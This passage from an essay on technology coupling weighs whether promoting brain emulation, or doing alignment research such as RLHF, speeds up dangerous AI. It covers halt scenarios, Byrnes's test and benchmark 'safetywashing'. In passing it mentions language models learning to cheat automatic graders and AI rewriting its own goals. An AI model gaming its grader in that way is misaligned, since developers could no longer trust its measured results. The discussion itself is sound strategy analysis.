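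With AI this far ahead, note 28 implies that promoting emulation would affect the order of events mainly through spillover into neuromorphic AI. That effect is probably small. An appendix to djbinder's memo, written mostly by the AI model Claude, assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3 percent of AI progress and that $100 million would be about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 percent, or less than a day of acceleration for each year until human-level AI. If both shares are 10 percent, the result is about four days per year.

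This estimate concerns the speed of AI progress, whereas Bostrom worried mainly that the kind of AI that arrives first would change. But if the AI Futures Project is roughly right, a push for emulation that starts now has very little time to make neuromorphic AI arrive before synthetic AI. On current forecasts, then, the stronger objection to a push is that it would achieve almost nothing, rather than that it would be dangerous.

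### A long halt to AI development

Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause in AI development, followed by an international agreement. If governments held AI below human level for two decades or more, emulation could come first, and Bostrom's third condition might then hold.

Djbinder considers a halt that begins when AI is already capable enough to help complete emulation in about 12 months. Pushing emulation beforehand matters only if the halt lasts long enough for the accelerated project to finish but collapses before the slower one would have. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, emulation takes T months with the push, and the push saves Δ months, then the probability of this is about hΔe^(−hT). This probability peaks at Δ/(eT), when h = 1/T. Djbinder estimates that $100 million would save about 0.3 months, so the probability is at most 0.9 percent.

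Djbinder then uses a more typical 0.3 percent, and assumes a 1 percent chance that emulations are useful and governments agree to a halt. If having emulations in time would reduce existential risk by ten percentage points in that case, the $100 million reduces it by about three in a million overall. These inputs are guesses, but most of them would have to be far too low for the push to look important.

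If a halt began before AI could do most of the work, human researchers would have more influence. If emulation took twenty years with a large push and twenty-two without it, the same reasoning would give a probability of up to about 3.5 percent.

Bostrom's original coupling would also be stronger in that world. If a halt stopped companies from developing synthetic AI but didn't restrict brain research, partial brain emulations would become an attractive way around it, and companies would have years to use them. Anyone who wanted to promote emulation during a halt would therefore need the halt to cover neuromorphic AI as well. Regulators would have to distinguish brain models meant for emulation from those meant for AI, even when the two were the same software.

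## Safety research that also advances AI, and other later uses

Like research on brain models, some work meant to make AI safe can serve a second purpose, because it also helps companies build more capable AI. People who argue about whether to fund this work are therefore arguing about a technology coupling, though they rarely use that term.

Few later writers seem to have used Bostrom's term "technology coupling". Katja Grace came close in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), writing that emulation is "coupled" with neuromorphic AI. The principle of differential technological development has spread much further, usually without the term. *Differential technological development*, an introduction for newcomers, quotes chapter 14 at length on the principle and the futility objection but leaves out couplings. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, which maps the book's central argument and applies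 the principle to cognitive enhancement and to superintelligence itself, also leaves them out.

The omission matters most for AI safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) draws on chapter 14 to ask whether humanity should want superintelligence sooner or later. It recommends safety research as "robustly positive", meaning very likely to do good in a wide range of scenarios, because it is unlikely to backfire. Anyone who thinks safety research is coupled to AI capabilities would dispute this.

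### The case that useful safety research speeds up AI

Work on the control problem is now usually called alignment research. Some opponents of emulation research think it has the same flaw as emulation, because researchers can't learn how to align a powerful AI without learning more about how powerful AI works. If they publish what they learn, companies will use it to build more capable systems. If they keep it secret, they cut themselves off from people who could help, and the problem is too hard for a small group.

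These critics think history supports them. Safety researchers who avoided deep learning and theories of intelligent agents did not find out how to align AI. Those who worked on these topics in public didn't either, but they did speed up AI. The failure of both groups to find out how to align AI is weak evidence, since they would also have failed so far if the problem were merely hard and the field young.

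Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good example of safety research that also advanced AI. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI then used the method to make ChatGPT. The training made the model both better behaved and easier to sell, which fits Bostrom's phrase "an obvious and irresistible application". It is harder to say how much sooner superintelligence might arrive as a result, because other companies might soon have found the method themselves. Nielsen, among others, has argued that some alignment work has plausibly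 sped up superintelligence and may have done more harm than good.

McAleese's figures help show when a project like this is worthwhile. McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. Suppose a safety project achieves as much as *a* years of ordinary alignment research but brings superintelligence forward by *c* years, so that researchers lose *c* years of work. If each year of work lowers the risk by *r*, the project lowers it by *r*(*a* − *c*). At McAleese's rate, a project that achieves six months' worth of alignment research and brings superintelligence forward by two months lowers the risk by about a third of a percentage point. If it brings superintelligence forward by nine months, it raises the risk by about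 a quarter of a point.

The project helps only if *a* is larger than *c*, whatever the value of *r*, so people can use this comparison even if they reject McAleese's guesses. The comparison leaves out the other dangers humanity faces while it waits for superintelligence, but on McAleese's figures these total less than a tenth of a point per year.

### Byrnes's test

Byrnes thinks researchers should judge each result separately, by asking whether anyone could build powerful AI without it. If nobody could, somebody will find the result before powerful AI exists, and alignment researchers will have it in time whether or not they look for it. Publishing it early mainly brings AI closer. Byrnes complains that researchers often see that alignment requires a result and publish it without noticing that AI requires it too. If powerful AI doesn't require the result, safety researchers may be the only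 people who would ever find it.

Byrnes's example comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers have to choose a reward function, the rule that scores what an AI does, and build a system that gets a high score. He argues that alignment depends on the first task, but that building powerful AI hardly requires it, so almost everyone in the field ignores it. A company could build a system that is extremely good at maximizing a score before anybody knows which score would make the system treat people well.

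The test needs a qualification about timing, because a result that AI requires can be worth publishing early if something else is holding AI back. Suppose that somebody would otherwise find the result in five years, and that powerful AI would arrive in ten. If AI is waiting on this result, publishing it today might bring AI forward to year five. Alignment researchers would still have five years to build on the result, but they would lose five years of other work. If AI is waiting on more computing power instead, it still arrives in year ten, and alignment researchers have ten years to build on the result instead of five.

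The example is also less clear-cut now, because companies have their own reasons to want rewards that are hard to cheat. They train language models on large numbers of automatically graded tasks, and a model that learns to cheat the grader is less useful to them. Only narrower questions pass Byrnes's test, such as what kind of reward would make an AI care about people.

The critics agree that such work is probably safe and that somebody should do it. But they expect it to fail, partly because it is safe. They think a solution must deal with reflective stability, or whether an AI that examines and changes itself keeps its original goals. They also think this requires understanding the core of how intelligence works, which would help people build powerful AI.

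Byrnes answers that this asks too much. Each generation hands the world to the next with no guarantee of what it will decide, and hopes that it has good dispositions. He thinks people could give an AI a good disposition too, though it would be hard. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because human nature changes little between generations, while an AI might be able to rewrite its own nature.

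Byrnes and the critics also disagree about how much to trust judgments of particular projects. Many researchers have said that a lot of progress on alignment justified a little acceleration. The critics think the results were bad and that grantmakers couldn't tell in advance. One critic helped write a theoretical paper on how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements, and now thinks publishing it was probably a mistake. Byrnes also starts out skeptical of claims that a project's benefit to alignment justifies the acceleration, but he compares rejecting all of them to ignoring a warning of catastrophe because earlier warnings were wrong. In the terms used above, he thinks people can sometimes tell that *a* is much larger than *c*, while the critics think they usually can't.

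### Measuring the link

Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure something close to this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of several dozen language models on common tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined them into a single capabilities score for each model, weighting the tests to best capture the differences between models. This score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the test results. They then checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

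Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. The correlation was about 0.8 for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgment. On a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons, more capable models did worse because they knew more. The researchers warned that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

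How closely calibration appears to track capabilities can depend heavily on the measure used. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it reports 70 percent confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A model that gives every answer 50 percent confidence and is right half the time scores 0.25, while one that gives every answer 90 percent confidence and is right nine times in ten scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second scores better because it is right more often. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores followed capabilities closely, with a correlation above 0.9, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of about 0.2.

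These correlations compare models, whereas a coupling concerns what research leads to. A company could train a series of ever larger models without doing any safety research, and their scores on TruthfulQA would probably still rise, because larger models know more. The high correlation would then come from size and wouldn't show that work on truthfulness makes models more capable. A low correlation doesn't rule out a coupling. If every company adopted a safety method that made all models equally more useful, the differences between models would stay the same, so the correlation wouldn't reflect the method's effect.

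It would be more informative to train the same model with and without a safety method and compare what the two versions can do, but this would measure only the method's direct effect on one model. To learn whether publishing the method brought powerful AI closer, researchers would have to find out who used it and what they would have done without it.

A high correlation is still useful to a funder. If a safety score rises whenever companies build larger models, a safety researcher can probably do more good elsewhere. For much the same reason, Byrnes would not work on any result that AI requires.

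### When two technologies can't be advanced separately

Differential technological development depends on changing the relative timing of technologies, which is difficult if they advance together. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish technologies that increase risk from three kinds that reduce it. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology, defensive technologies protect against it without changing it, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024) presents the same approach under a new name. Human feedback is a safety technology under this scheme, so a funder who looked only at the category would miss that it also advances AI.

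The 2022 work also finds that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of some harmful technologies. This is encouraging for safety research that also advances AI. Once every company uses human feedback, a further study of its weaknesses advances AI much less than the original method did.

Sandberg expects the strategy to work best when a safety technology acts directly on the problem, and thinks it is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often both good and bad. AI is a general-purpose technology, yet he also calls the case for putting alignment ahead of capabilities "very clear", since powerful AI would probably be disastrous if it arrived before a way to make it safe. The two claims are compatible if it is possible to know that alignment should come first without knowing which projects would bring that about.

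He also argues that safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research, because safety features that engineers add late in a project often do little good. The American military took years to install the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. If AI is similar, safety researchers will have to work closely with the people making a system more capable, rather than wait until it is finished.

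AI companies go further and argue that they must build better systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen thinks they are right if the aim is to align one particular system. But he expects building better systems to be destabilizing, because it will also lead to highly capable systems that nobody has aligned. Small teams can often build systems that outperform today's best within a few years, and these teams may not share the original developer's values. He concludes that people from different backgrounds should independently and regularly reassess which technologies reduce risk.

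A coupling can also count in favor of a dangerous technology if the remedy for its harms depends on that technology. Once the technology exists, slowing research no longer postpones the danger and instead delays the remedy. Someone who had good reasons to oppose the research may therefore have to support it a few years later.

### Forecasting and misuse

Couplings are hard to forecast, and Soviet censors missed the one that led to stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks forecasting is easier when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps or when it spreads slowly. People could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built them, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. That forecast covered only what a weapon would do, whereas forecasting a coupling also requires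 predicting which other technology the research will lead to, and roughly when.

An argument with many steps is more likely to contain an error. In *Superintelligence 27*, Grace cautions readers against brittle arguments because the chapter relies on many detailed lines of reasoning. If each of the four premises in Bostrom's case against promoting emulation were 80 percent likely, and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent.

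People can also misuse the idea. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that technologies are so intertwined that only ending all technological progress would hold back the harmful ones in the long run. If he was right, people could object to almost any project by pointing to something dangerous it might eventually lead to, or excuse it by pointing to something useful. Byrnes sees many such excuses, and says that nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to invent a more powerful kind of AI than language models already describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness".

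Von Neumann was writing about the long run, though. He thought that governments could keep military science separate from open science for perhaps half a decade, which is a long time for somebody trying to finish a safeguard first. A funding decision should depend on whether one technology will bring another forward soon and by a significant amount. Anyone who claims that it will should be able to name the component that both technologies need, predict which will arrive first and estimate what would happen without the project.

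The argument against emulation can meet this standard, with a model of how cortical circuits learn as the shared component. An opponent can then ask whether a company like Flourish would soon develop that model anyway. The component also has to be irreplaceable. Computers need switches, for instance, but Sandberg points out that relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all serve as switches, so blocking transistors would not have prevented computers.

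A company that says it must build a more capable model for the sake of safety should have to be equally specific. It should say what researchers could learn from the new model that they can't learn from existing ones, how soon they would learn it, and whether a competitor would otherwise have built a similar model. If a competitor would have done so within months, building the model does little harm, but it may also do little for safety, because researchers might have learned the same things from the competitor's model.
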